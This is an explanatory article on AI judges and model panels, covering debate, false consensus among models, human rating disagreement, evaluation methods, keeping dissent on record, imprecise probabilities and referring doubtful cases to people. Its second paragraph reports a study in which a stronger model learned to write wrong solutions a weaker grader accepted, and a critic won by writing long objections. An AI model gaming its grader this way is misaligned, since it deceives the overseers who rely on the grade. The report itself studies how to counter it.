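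In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar science and technology, and people chose which of two statements they thought was true. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single copy argued for one side, accuracy didn't improve. The gain is encouraging, but guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the human judges were still far from reliable. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

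An opponent can also help during training. When a weaker model grades a stronger one, the stronger model learns to write wrong solutions that the grader accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) added a critic rewarded for convincing the grader that a solution was wrong. The grader then stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy on new mathematics problems rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. But in early experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long objections. One side could still mislead the grader, even though the opponents had not reached a false consensus.

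### What human groups add

People who see one another's estimates can also converge without getting closer to the truth. Li and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and co-authors showing that social influence can make a group's opinions less diverse and weaken the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of errors in many separate estimates to cancel out. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that people move towards the most common estimates, so a group can appear to agree on a value far from the truth.

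Social influence can still help individuals. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions, then revised their answers after seeing the others'. The median error fell from 11.9 to 9.8 on a scale of 100 over three rounds. This doesn't contradict Lorenz and co-authors, because individuals can improve by moving towards the group's average even if that average doesn't change, much as Shu's judges improved while the panel did not. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether influence helps a group depends on how centralized the influence is and how the first estimates were distributed.

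The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey studied in the 1960s, tries to control this influence by collecting judgments in rounds and deciding what participants learn between them. In the classical form, participants receive figures such as the panel's average or median. A dissenter can then see how far she is from the others but not why they disagree. Li and colleagues' InfoDelphi system is named after the method, but it passes on the arguments and withholds the figures.

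### Reasons or numbers of supporters?

Hao and colleagues showed that the number of peers supporting an answer strongly affects a model's response. They gave GPT-4o the answers of four constructed peers and varied how many were right. It answered correctly 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The first correct peer added only 8.4 percentage points, but it should have made most of the difference if GPT-4o only needed to see the right answer to recognize it. Following the majority can be sensible, but it is much less sensible when the peers are copies of one model that have already read each other's answers.

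We can test whether reasons have an effect of their own by keeping the number of supporters the same and changing only the reasons. Good reasons should help right answers more than wrong ones. In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, when models saw only bare answers, those with a wrong answer adopted an available right one 33% of the time, and those with a right answer adopted a wrong one 24% of the time, after adjusting for how many peers supported each model's first answer. When models saw full reasoning, these rates rose to 40% and 32%. The reasoning made right and wrong answers more persuasive by about the same amount, so it didn't make the models better at choosing whom to follow.

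If reasons decide the outcome of a debate, a correct minority should win more often than a wrong one. In panels of identical models, however, Carro and colleagues found that correct minorities gave up their answers more often than wrong minorities accepted the right one, even when the correct minorities had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, which is a reason to prefer mixed panels even if their errors are still correlated.

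A reason can settle a disagreement when the other judges can check it and find that it holds, however few judges started on that side. One of Shu's judges found a bug in a piece of code, then withdrew the objection because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". The number of reviewers had no bearing on whether the bug was there, which the other six could have checked by working through an input that made the code fail.

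## What if a question has no single right answer?

A judge who suspects a bug in some code can run it and find out. Many of the questions that developers give to AI judges can't be checked this way. Suppose a football fan posts "You people ruin every match", and a website wants to know whether the post is hateful. "You people" could mean the other team's supporters or an ethnic group. The post could be an insult or a joke between friends. "Hateful" is also vague, since there is no exact point at which contempt becomes hate. And people who agree on all of this may still disagree about how much rudeness a public forum should allow. Learning whom the fan was addressing would help clarify the post, but it wouldn't settle where hate begins or what the forum should allow.

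Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, asked 20 people about each of 200 Twitter posts: "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" On average, two people gave a post the same label 73.9% of the time, compared with about 67% if they had labelled at random with the same overall share of yes answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.20.

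### Disagreement that more raters do not remove

If people disagreed only because some of them were careless, their answers would scatter around one value, and we could find it by asking more people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, using the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They took 500 pairs of sentences from five existing collections and showed each pair to 50 people, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

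For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, which is what random errors around one true answer would produce. The second could combine several bell curves. It rarely predicted the ten remaining ratings worse than the first, as it would have if the additional curves had only fitted accidents in the data. For 20% of the pairs, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Most pairs had a single cluster of answers, so one label is often adequate.

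Missing context didn't explain the disagreement either. In another experiment, people compared two words, such as "boating" and "picnicking", two sentences containing them, or a full paragraph and a sentence. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The evidence for separate clusters of ratings was also stronger with sentences or paragraphs than with single words. Fatigue from reading long texts could explain some of the increase in variance, but random errors by tired people would not produce separate clusters.

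*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) presents ChaosNLI, a data set with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Workers had to pass a test before they could label, and about a tenth of the items they then saw had known answers. The researchers blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of these right.

Two of the items show why so many labels are useful. Five labels gave the same result for both, even though people were evenly divided on one and nearly unanimous on the other. The first item is about whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", and the second is about whether a woman wearing headphones is listening to music. In the original collection, three of the five people who labelled each item said that the statement followed, and two said that it might or might not be true. Among 100 new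 people, the parachute item split 50 to 50, but only 7 thought the woman was definitely listening to music.

For two of ChaosNLI's three parts, Nie and colleagues chose only items with a 3–2 vote. The new majority contradicted the old label on 25% of the items in one part and 32% in the other. Those contradicted items make up about 4% and 5% of the full collections they came from. The researchers did not select the third part for disagreement, and its items originally had one label each. The new majority contradicted 11% of those labels.

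### Sixty say yes and forty say no

Suppose that 60 out of 100 people call the football post hateful and 40 do not. The table compares three AI judges. The last column gives the average squared distance between the judge's output and each person's answer, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Judge | Same output on every run? | Matches the majority | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | Yes | Always | 0.40 |
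| Says yes in 60% of runs | No | In 60% of runs | 0.48 |
| Reports 60% | Yes | Always, if rounded | 0.24 |

The judge that always answers yes is perfectly repeatable and always matches the majority. But it would give the same answer if all 100 people had said yes, so a user learns nothing about the 40 who disagreed. The judge that reports 60% is equally repeatable, and anyone who needs a verdict can round its answer to yes. No other single number has a lower squared distance from the 100 people's answers.

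The 60% is the share of people who would say yes, not the probability that the post is hateful. If 60 out of 100 doctors thought an infection was bacterial, their split would be evidence about a fact, and a lab culture could show that the other 40 were right. No such test exists for the post. Reporting the split as a probability would suggest that there is a right answer and we just don't know it.

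The majority view of a small panel is unreliable. If the website asks five people drawn at random from a large population with the same 60–40 split, there is about a 32% chance that most of them will say no. An evaluator who treats the panel's label as the truth would then mark the always-yes judge wrong, even though neither the judge nor the post had changed.

### How forced choices misrank AI judges

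Developers usually test an AI judge by comparing its labels with human ones. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when a single rater would accept more than one label, which they call rating indeterminacy. A rater who thinks yes and no are both reasonable still has to pick one if the form allows only one answer. The form could instead let raters mark every answer they find reasonable.

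The next table gives a made-up example for one post. When people accept both answers but have to choose, they pick yes half the time. Judge A holds the same views as the people but always picks yes when it accepts both. Judge B never accepts both answers.

| | Accepts only yes | Accepts only no | Accepts both | Says yes when forced to choose | Accepts yes at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
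| Judge A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge B | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

A forced-choice test ranks Judge B first because it matches the people exactly. But a cautious website may want to remove posts that many people could reasonably call hateful. For that purpose, Judge A is exactly right and Judge B is 15 percentage points too low.

More forced choices wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the people and Judge B give the same forced answers for different reasons. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show which answers raters find acceptable unless the raters have instructions for cases where several answers fit. A "maybe" option for posts where yes and no are both reasonable would be enough here.

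Experiments by Guerdan and colleagues suggest that the problem can be serious. In an earlier version of their study, with eight models, the standard method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh at judging whether online comments were toxic. When the researchers counted every acceptable answer, Mistral Small was best, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with human ones. In the final version, which covers 11 tasks and nine models, they report that the standard method can select judges that perform up to 31% worse than those their own method selects.

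The ranking doesn't always change. On one textual inference task, both methods chose the same judge. The results also depend on how people's forced choices relate to the full set of answers they would accept, so the researchers tried different assumptions about this. Developers who already have forced choices may not need to start again, because collecting both kinds of rating for a sample of 100 was enough to select judges almost as well as if the relation between the two were fully known.

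Merging human ratings into one label can also make AI judges look better than people. In the 60–40 case, two randomly chosen people agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while the always-yes judge matches the majority every time. Comparing 52% with 100% is unfair, because a randomly chosen person scored against the majority, as the judge was, would match it 60% of the time.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) looks for this effect in three tests of AI judges for software engineering. One test used commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. Six people rated each message from 0 to 4, and their ratings differed by at least two points on 45% to 50% of the messages. GPT-4 seemed to beat humans at judging how well these disputed messages explained a change, but scoring the humans the same way reduced its advantage.

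Testing an AI judge only on items that human raters disagree about also gives it a misleading advantage over those raters, because its own ratings played no part in choosing the items. A human rater put in the judge's place on disputed code summaries showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4 Turbo. Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the human baseline, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges.

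### Can an AI judge predict how people will split?

To report 60%, a judge has to learn how divided people are, which training on majority labels doesn't teach. Models can find the most common answer without predicting how answers are spread. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) makes this claim about emotions in its title.

In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) train judges on individual ratings instead. They leave the model's weights unchanged and add a small component that shifts its internal activations at one layer. A proper scoring rule rewards the judge for predicting the full distribution of human ratings. They compare the predicted and actual distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions that don't overlap.

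For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the average distance between the predicted and human distributions over 14 sets of ratings fell from 0.565 to 0.352. Adjusting only the model's final outputs reduced it to 0.377 at best. The judge became better at predicting average human scores as well as their spread, with the mean rank correlation for the averages rising from 0.449 to 0.579. Retraining the model's weights, a method from *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), brought the predictions even closer to the human distribution but changed about 88 times as many parameters.

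A distance of 0.352 is still large, close to the 0.40 between the always-yes judge and the 60–40 split. Part of the distance may come from the human data, because a handful of ratings gives only a rough estimate of how a population would answer. On ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item, the distance fell from 0.371 to 0.198.

The predicted split also depends on who supplied the ratings. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-Black raters were more likely to call African American English toxic. A judge trained on those raters' answers might predict that 60% of raters would call a post toxic, even if few people in another group would object to it.

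Models may at least help find texts that divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with a human coder whose labels were not used to sort the texts as clear or ambiguous. In the studies where coders were more reliable, agreement averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguity in the texts or instructions. But texts that are merely difficult could produce the same pattern, because people and models would both make more mistakes on them.

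### The case for giving everyone the same answer

A judge that says yes in 60% of runs reproduces the human split, but it would be a bad moderator because it would remove one fan's post and leave an identical post by another fan online.

In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that such differences do great harm. Econlib quotes their definition of system noise as "unwanted variability in judgments that should ideally be identical". getAbstract's *You've Got a "Noise" Problem and You Don't Even Know It* retells one of their cases, in which two men with no criminal record cashed counterfeit cheques for similar amounts. One judge imposed 15 years in prison and another 30 days. Even if each judge could have defended the sentence with a theory of punishment, the men's treatment would still have depended on which judge heard the case.

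People can also plan around a rule that always gives the same result. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let users see, examine and challenge the website's view. A written rule can also avoid the contradictions that arose from separate majority votes in the insurance example.

But someone has to decide which view to write into the rule, and they may ignore people who had no part in writing it. Any mistake in a uniform rule also recurs in every case, much as shared errors shut some applicants out of every interview in Kim and colleagues' simulated job market.

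The fairness argument is strong, but it concerns how the website treats its users and is no reason to hide how people judged the post. The website can remove the post every time and still record that 40 out of 100 people would have kept it.

### Telling noise from ambiguity

Kahneman points out in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* that we can identify noise only in a set of judgments, not in a single one. But a set of labels from different people isn't enough to identify it, because a 60–40 split looks the same whether people were careless or held different views. Two further tests can help distinguish these causes.

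One way to distinguish noise from a difference in values is to ask the same people again. When a radiologist's reading of the same mammogram changes from day to day, that is occasion noise, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Disagreement caused by this kind of noise should shrink when people reconsider, while a difference in values should persist.

*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) repeated its ratings of photographs after five months. People's new ratings correlated at 0.788 with their own earlier ones, compared with about 0.67 between different people. If we treat each rating as the sum of a shared judgment, a lasting personal view and passing variation, these account for roughly 67%, 12% and 21% of the variance in ratings. Passing variation was therefore almost twice as large as lasting disagreement, although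 some of it may reflect sincere changes of mind over the five months.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were. On a subset of 250 texts, their first scores were almost unrelated, but when two of them scored the texts again, their scores had a correlation of 0.678. Most of the disagreement seems to have been noise, but the improvement may be exaggerated. The subset included texts whose first scores were more than 50 points apart, and differences that large tend to shrink on any second attempt.

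AI judges also have occasion noise, meaning that a judge's scores for the same item vary between runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) examines this variation.

People and models can repeat the same error, so an answer that persists can still be a mistake, and it helps to ask for reasons. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 textual inference items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. In a second round, they judged whether the labels and explanations were valid. These judgments can distinguish a minority label that people accept after reading the reason from one that the annotator who gave it later rejects.

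The other test is to make the question clearer. Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 posts to two more groups of 20 people and asked whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech". One group received detailed guidelines, and the other only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
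| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The guidelines removed most of the disagreement, so carelessness can't have been its main cause. The short definition had no such effect, probably because people still had to decide the difficult cases by their own standards. This also helps explain why extra context didn't reduce disagreement in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's experiment. People who read a paragraph about boating learn more about the situation, but not how to decide whether a statement follows from it.

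Clarification doesn't always work this well. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured uncertainty from missing context separately from disagreement between people, then added context to reduce the first and had people discuss the item to reduce the second. Among the most uncertain tenth of cases, uncertainty from missing context fell by 21.4% for ratings of how similar two words were and by 25.7% for ratings of how toxic comments were. Disagreement between people fell by 22.2% for the words but only 11.2% for the comments, where values probably matter more.

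Clearer wording may produce agreement by changing the question. The group with detailed guidelines only had to say whether a post met the criteria, not whether they found it hateful. Their agreement makes the guidelines usable as a rule, but it isn't evidence that they would have chosen the same rule themselves.

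## When is coherence a warning sign, and how can disagreement be kept on record?

Guidelines, votes, debates and projection can all make judgments fit together, and the final numbers look just like those good evidence would have produced. To tell whether the coherence came from evidence or from the procedure, we have to look at the models' answers from before the procedure, or test the system in ways the procedure did not prepare it for.

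In an invented case, a city is replacing a ferry with a tunnel and has to decide in October whether to renew the ferry's contract for the winter. It asks seven models for the probability that the tunnel will open by the end of December. Working separately, they answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. They then read one another's answers and discuss the case, and all seven end at 0.8. The city's officials see only this unanimous forecast.

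### Testing a unanimous answer

The easiest test is to compare the first independent answers with the final ones. Discussion improves a forecast only if it gives the models new information or arguments, so we should be able to name the fact or argument that changed the dissenting models' forecasts. It is a bad sign if the final number is the one most models started near and the dissenters' reasons have disappeared. Here, the reasons given by the models at 0.4 and 0.3 included the fact that the safety authority had not scheduled its final inspection, but the panel's final statement leaves this out. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which tracks facts through discussions between language models, also found that the models converged while losing facts critical to the issue.

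The move to 0.8 also lacks the guarantee that comes with averaging.

| | Average squared error if the tunnel opens on time | Average squared error if it is late |
|---|---|---|
| Seven first answers | 0.141 | 0.541 |
| Their average, 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| After discussion, 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.640 |

Averaging lowers the error by 0.051 whether the tunnel opens on time or late. The discussion lowers it further if the tunnel opens on time but raises it if the tunnel is late, so the city gains from the discussion only if the majority was right.

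A consistency check is informative only if nobody has adjusted the system to pass it. Paleka and colleagues made such an adjustment for the negation check. Suppose the city's instructions require the probabilities of opening and not opening to add up to 1. The panel's 0.8 and 0.2 are then no evidence that its forecasts are sound. But the tunnel can't open without passing its inspection, and in a new session the panel gives only a 0.65 chance that it will pass by the end of December. Opening can't be more likely than passing, so at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, and the conflict concerns the fact that dropped out of the discussion.

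Rewording the question and reordering the options can show whether an answer depends on things that shouldn't matter. A model fails this test if its answer shifts enough to change the decision. The city asks each model whether the tunnel will still be closed in January, then lists possible opening dates in several orders. Each model's answers stay within 0.05 of its first one, so the panel passes, and sensitivity to wording doesn't explain the gap between 0.3 and 0.9.

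Matching answers may also rest on a single source or a shared bias. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies. We can look for a shared source by removing a document and asking again. If several answers move together, they should count as little more than one. The five optimistic models all relied on a press release from the tunnel's builder, and without it they answered between 0.45 and 0.55. Varying the models can also help on questions of value. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports that using a different model for each perspective significantly reduced artificial consensus in policy discussions.

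To find out whether the panel tends to be right, we need cases with known outcomes or, failing that, trusted human judgments. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why students went wrong in maths tutoring sessions. The models agreed more with one another (kappa 0.755 to 0.781) than with the labels that human raters had settled on (0.524 to 0.597). Adding judges may not help. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI judges with clinicians on 50 answers. All four were more lenient than the stricter clinician about whether an answer expressed appropriate uncertainty, and using more judges did not make the verdicts more valid.

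The city finds 20 earlier projects for which the panel's final, unanimous estimate was a 0.8 probability of opening on time. Only 11 of them did. If 0.8 had been the right probability each time, and the projects were independent, a result this low would occur about 1% of the time. With only 20 projects, though, the city can detect only large errors. If 13 had opened on time, the result could easily have been bad luck.

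The same projects can be used to check whether accuracy rose along with agreement. It is fairest to compare the answers after discussion with the average of the first answers, because discussion can improve individual answers while hardly improving the group's, as in Shu's experiment. Suppose the city's first answers averaged 0.7 on each of the 20 projects. The Brier score would then have worsened from 0.27 before discussion to 0.31 after it, even though all disagreement had disappeared.

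This gives the city good reason to distrust the 0.8 and to ask the safety authority when it will inspect the tunnel, though it doesn't show that the tunnel will be late. The unanimous 0.8 would have been much better supported if the dissenters had changed their minds because another model found a certificate showing that the tunnel had already passed inspection.

### What to store

The city could not have run most of these tests if the system had kept only the final answer. A useful record contains each model's first answer, reasons and sources, saved before any model sees another's. If the system projects forecasts, it should also save the originals, or at least the residual. *The Deliberative Illusion* suggests keeping a shared ledger of evidence and tracking caveats, which would make it harder for the caveat about the missing inspection date to disappear unnoticed.

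A minority report shows the dissent to the person who has to decide. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) found that 39.1% of votes among three debating models split two to one, and that the minority was right in 25.5% of those splits. That rate is high enough to justify showing the dissent, but not following it by default. The paper's classifier, trained to decide when to overturn the majority, made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points out of a possible 10.0. Asking a language model to make this decision lowered accuracy.

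Storing the dissenters' own words is safer than storing a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model represented the opinions of people who considered themselves in the minority less well than other people's.

Developers should also record disagreement among the people who label the data. On the three benchmarks that He and colleagues studied, more than a third of the items lacked high consensus among human raters, whichever criterion the raters applied. Developers can report an AI judge's results separately for items people agree on and items they don't.

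Deliberately varying how a question is asked, and which models answer it, can reveal disagreement that a single run of each model would miss. A proposal called "opinion fuzzing" is to ask the same question across many models, wordings and simulated personas, then study the pattern of answers instead of only averaging them. Combining twenty wordings, five models and four personas takes 400 short calls, which would cost about $4 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 11 cents with DeepSeek V3.2 at the prices given in the proposal. In a hypothetical forecast of US solar capacity, the answers range from 35% to 85%. Asking whether a target is "achievable" adds about 12 points, and four very high answers depend on an assumption about policy. A user could then correct for the wording and check the assumption.

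However, this method can create artificial disagreement. A persona told to be sceptical may give a lower number whatever the evidence, so differences between personas don't necessarily reflect genuine uncertainty. Repeating some prompts unchanged would show how much the answers vary by chance.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

The city could also report a range, 0.3 to 0.9. In the theory of imprecise probabilities, a rational person's opinion can be a set of probability distributions. Isaac Levi argued that rational agents should often treat more than one distribution as permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the philosopher James Joyce's interpretation of the set as a committee. Each member has a precise, coherent opinion compatible with the evidence, so accepting a range doesn't mean accepting contradictions.

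Joyce wants to represent the weight of evidence as well as its balance. A coin known to be fair gets a probability of exactly 0.5 for heads, while a coin of unknown bias gets the range 0 to 1. The statistician Peter Walley interprets the ends of a range as betting prices, where the lower end is the most a person would pay for a bet on the event and the upper end is the least they would accept to sell it. At prices in between, they can decline to bet.

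Suppose renewing the ferry costs $1 million, and having neither a ferry nor a tunnel costs $4 million. Cancelling the ferry is cheaper on average if the tunnel's chance of opening on time is above 0.75, so the city should cancel at 0.8 but renew at 0.7. If the estimate is a range from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected cost of cancelling is anywhere from $0.4 million to $2.8 million, which could be less or more than the cost of renewing. The city can look for more evidence, or adopt a further rule, such as choosing the option whose highest expected cost is lowest, in which case it renews.

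In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga argues that this kind of indecision is irrational. Suppose one bet loses $10 if a coin lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but someone whose probability for heads is the range 0 to 1 might refuse each in turn. Defenders of ranges reply that some decision rules for them forbid refusing both, which Elga has acknowledged. Others think refusing both can be permissible.

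Another objection uses an example from the philosopher Roger White, in which you know nothing about whether a claim is true. Someone who does know writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They paint over the coin's original markings so that you can't tell heads from tails, then toss it, and the claim lands face up. The coin now shows heads if and only if the claim is true, so each committee member's probability of heads becomes their probability of the claim. If those probabilities range from 0 to 1, your probability of heads now does too, although it was exactly 0.5 before the toss.

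This is called dilation, and it would also have happened if the denial had landed face up, so you could have predicted it. That seems to violate the Reflection Principle, the idea that your present opinions should match those you expect to have later. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that combining Joyce's account with this principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs.

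Defenders answer that each committee member satisfies the principle. A member who moves to 0.9 when the claim lands face up would move to 0.1 if the denial did, and the average is still 0.5. A group of people with different opinions about the claim could also start out agreeing about the coin and reasonably end up disagreeing. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar effects occur in a much broader class of theories. These replies make dilation less troubling, but dilation still shows that the width of a range does not reliably measure how little evidence there is. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can also produce a wide range, even though they provide more evidence than one witness would.

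Scoring ranges is a more practical problem. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but in 2012 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no score expressed as a single number can give the same strict incentive for honest ranges. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016), Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude that Joyce can't keep both his accuracy-based view of rational belief and his defence of ranges.

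Forecasts given as ranges can be tested for calibration, but the test is easy to cheat. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. Ten forecasts of 0.3 to 0.9 pass if between three and nine of the events happen. A forecaster who always answers 0 to 1 therefore always passes, much as one who always says 50% passes most consistency checks.

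*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) presents a way around the impossibility result. The person using the forecast tells the forecaster how likely she is to apply each of several rules for acting on a range, such as averaging it or preparing for the worst case. The score then depends on a rule drawn at random, which makes reporting the true range the best strategy. A system that has stored its first answers can avoid the problem more simply by scoring each of the seven forecasts separately, because each is a precise number with its own Brier score.

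### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A system can also decline to decide and refer the question to a person. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes conformal social choice, a method for determining when a panel of AI models should do this. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered exam questions with ten options, then debated for three more rounds. Each model gave a probability for every option, and the method averaged these probabilities.

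The method then uses questions with known answers to set a threshold. Suppose there are 99 of them. Each gets a score of 1 minus the average probability that the panel gave to the correct answer, so a high score means that the panel considered the truth unlikely. For a target of 95%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. With n questions and an allowed error rate of α, it is the score with rank

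(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the threshold is 0.98, the method keeps every option on a new question whose average probability is at least 0.02. As long as the new question is drawn the same way as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The method therefore keeps the correct answer at least 95% of the time, even if the models are badly calibrated. If only one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses between them. If none remain, a person reviews the whole case.

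The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and 23.9% of these ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. Including the questions on which they agreed from the start, the models were unanimously wrong on 586 and unanimously right on 3,434. The table shows how often the method flagged each kind by keeping more than one option. The overall share of automatic decisions is calculated from the results for the eight fields.

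| Field | Unanimous wrong answers flagged | Unanimous right answers flagged | Questions decided automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 11.4% | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% | 87.2% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% | 6.2% |
| All eight fields | 81.9% | 31.9% | 63% |

The last column comes from a version that stops the debate as soon as one option remains. The 95% guarantee doesn't cover that version, because it applies only to a round chosen in advance.

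Overall, the flags were useful. About 15% of all unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 4% of those the method did not flag. In law, however, the method caught the errors only by flagging almost everything, and in maths it missed 31 of the 35 unanimous errors. Its guarantee holds only on average across all questions, so it does not ensure that the method will flag the ones the panel gets wrong. Because the panel was already right on about 94% of the maths questions, the method could reach its target there while hardly ever keeping a second option.

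A simpler rule, which flagged every answer with an average probability below 0.95, did about as well. It flagged 79.4% of the unanimous errors and 26.8% of the unanimous right answers. The conformal method adds the guarantee and a list of plausible options for the reviewer, but the list would be of little use on a yes-or-no question such as the tunnel's opening.

Debate also made strict guarantees harder to achieve. With a target of 99%, the method had to keep more options as the debate went on, and in law it finished with an average of 9.2 out of ten. The models had become so confident in some of their errors that they gave the correct answer almost no probability.

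### What this costs, and when one number is enough

Keeping disagreement visible takes time. In the exam test, a reviewer would have had to look at almost 1,600 flagged unanimous answers, about 70% of which were right. People who see that many false alarms may stop checking carefully. Running three models for four rounds also takes 12 model calls per question, and any decision sent to a person has to wait until someone reviews it.

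Some of the spread may be noise. If each of the city's models had given anything from 0.3 to 0.9 when asked the same question again, the seven first answers would not represent seven views. Averaging many runs would then be better than asking an official to interpret the differences.

A single number is also easier to defend when the question has a checkable answer and the system has a good record on similar cases. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five AI judges with three people. On cultural questions with verifiable answers, the judges agreed with the people 88% as much as the people agreed with each other. On two subjective criteria, the figures were 58% and 66%.

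Even real disagreement can be irrelevant to a decision. If renewing the ferry cost $3 million instead of $1 million, cancelling would be cheaper whenever the tunnel had more than a 25% chance of opening on time. All seven first answers are above 25%, so the officials would need only one number. The system could keep the other answers on file for the next audit.
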